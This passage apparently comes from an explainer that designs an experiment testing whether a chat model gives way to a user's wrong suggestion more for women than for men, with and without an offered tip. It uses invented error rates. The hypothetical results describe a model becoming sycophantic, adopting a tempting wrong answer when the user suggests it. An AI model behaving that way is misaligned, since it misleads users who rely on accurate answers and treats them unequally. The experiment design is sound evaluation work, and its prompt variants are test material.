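- **Opinion:** none, or "I think the answer is B", where B is a tempting wrong answer
- **Reward:** none, or "I'll tip you $100 for a correct answer"

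This produces eight prompts per question. With 500 multiple-choice questions and five runs of each prompt, a model would give 20,000 answers, and the repeated runs would supply the noise floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model chooses B this often:

| User | No opinion, no tip | Suggests B, no tip | No opinion, tip | Suggests B, tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 5% | 25% | 5% | 27% |
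| Man | 5% | 20% | 5% | 22% |

When the user gives no opinion, the model makes as many mistakes for women as for men. When the user suggests B, the error rate rises by 20 points for women and 15 for men, so the model is sycophantic towards both, but more so towards women. The tip adds 2 points for both, but only when the user has suggested B, so it makes the model slightly more deferential regardless of gender.

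The 5-point difference combines four error rates, so the repeated runs matter. With one run per prompt, its standard error would be about 3 points, too large for a firm conclusion. Five runs would reduce it to about 1.3 points if all the questions behaved alike. Because they won't, the experimenter should estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions, as Huang and colleagues did.

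On a question about childbirth, a woman's suggestion might be better evidence than a man's, so giving it more weight would be appropriate adaptation. The main set of questions should therefore cover topics on which women and men are equally likely to be right. A smaller set should include questions where the user's gender changes the answer, such as the one about iron. This helps check whether a model that shows no gender difference in the main set is just ignoring what users say about themselves.

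A few additions would rule out the most likely alternative explanations. Each cue should appear in several wordings. An irrelevant remark of the same form, such as "I am left-handed", would show how much any personal statement changes the answers. Some prompts should suggest the right answer, since a model that rejects every suggestion isn't a good adviser either. The experimenter could replace the neutral tip with "I'll tip you $100 if you agree with me" to test a reward that could invite sycophancy. The experimenter should also run a sample of the prompts on the chat website, in new conversations with memory switched off, so that earlier chats can't reveal a different gender from the one in the prompt.
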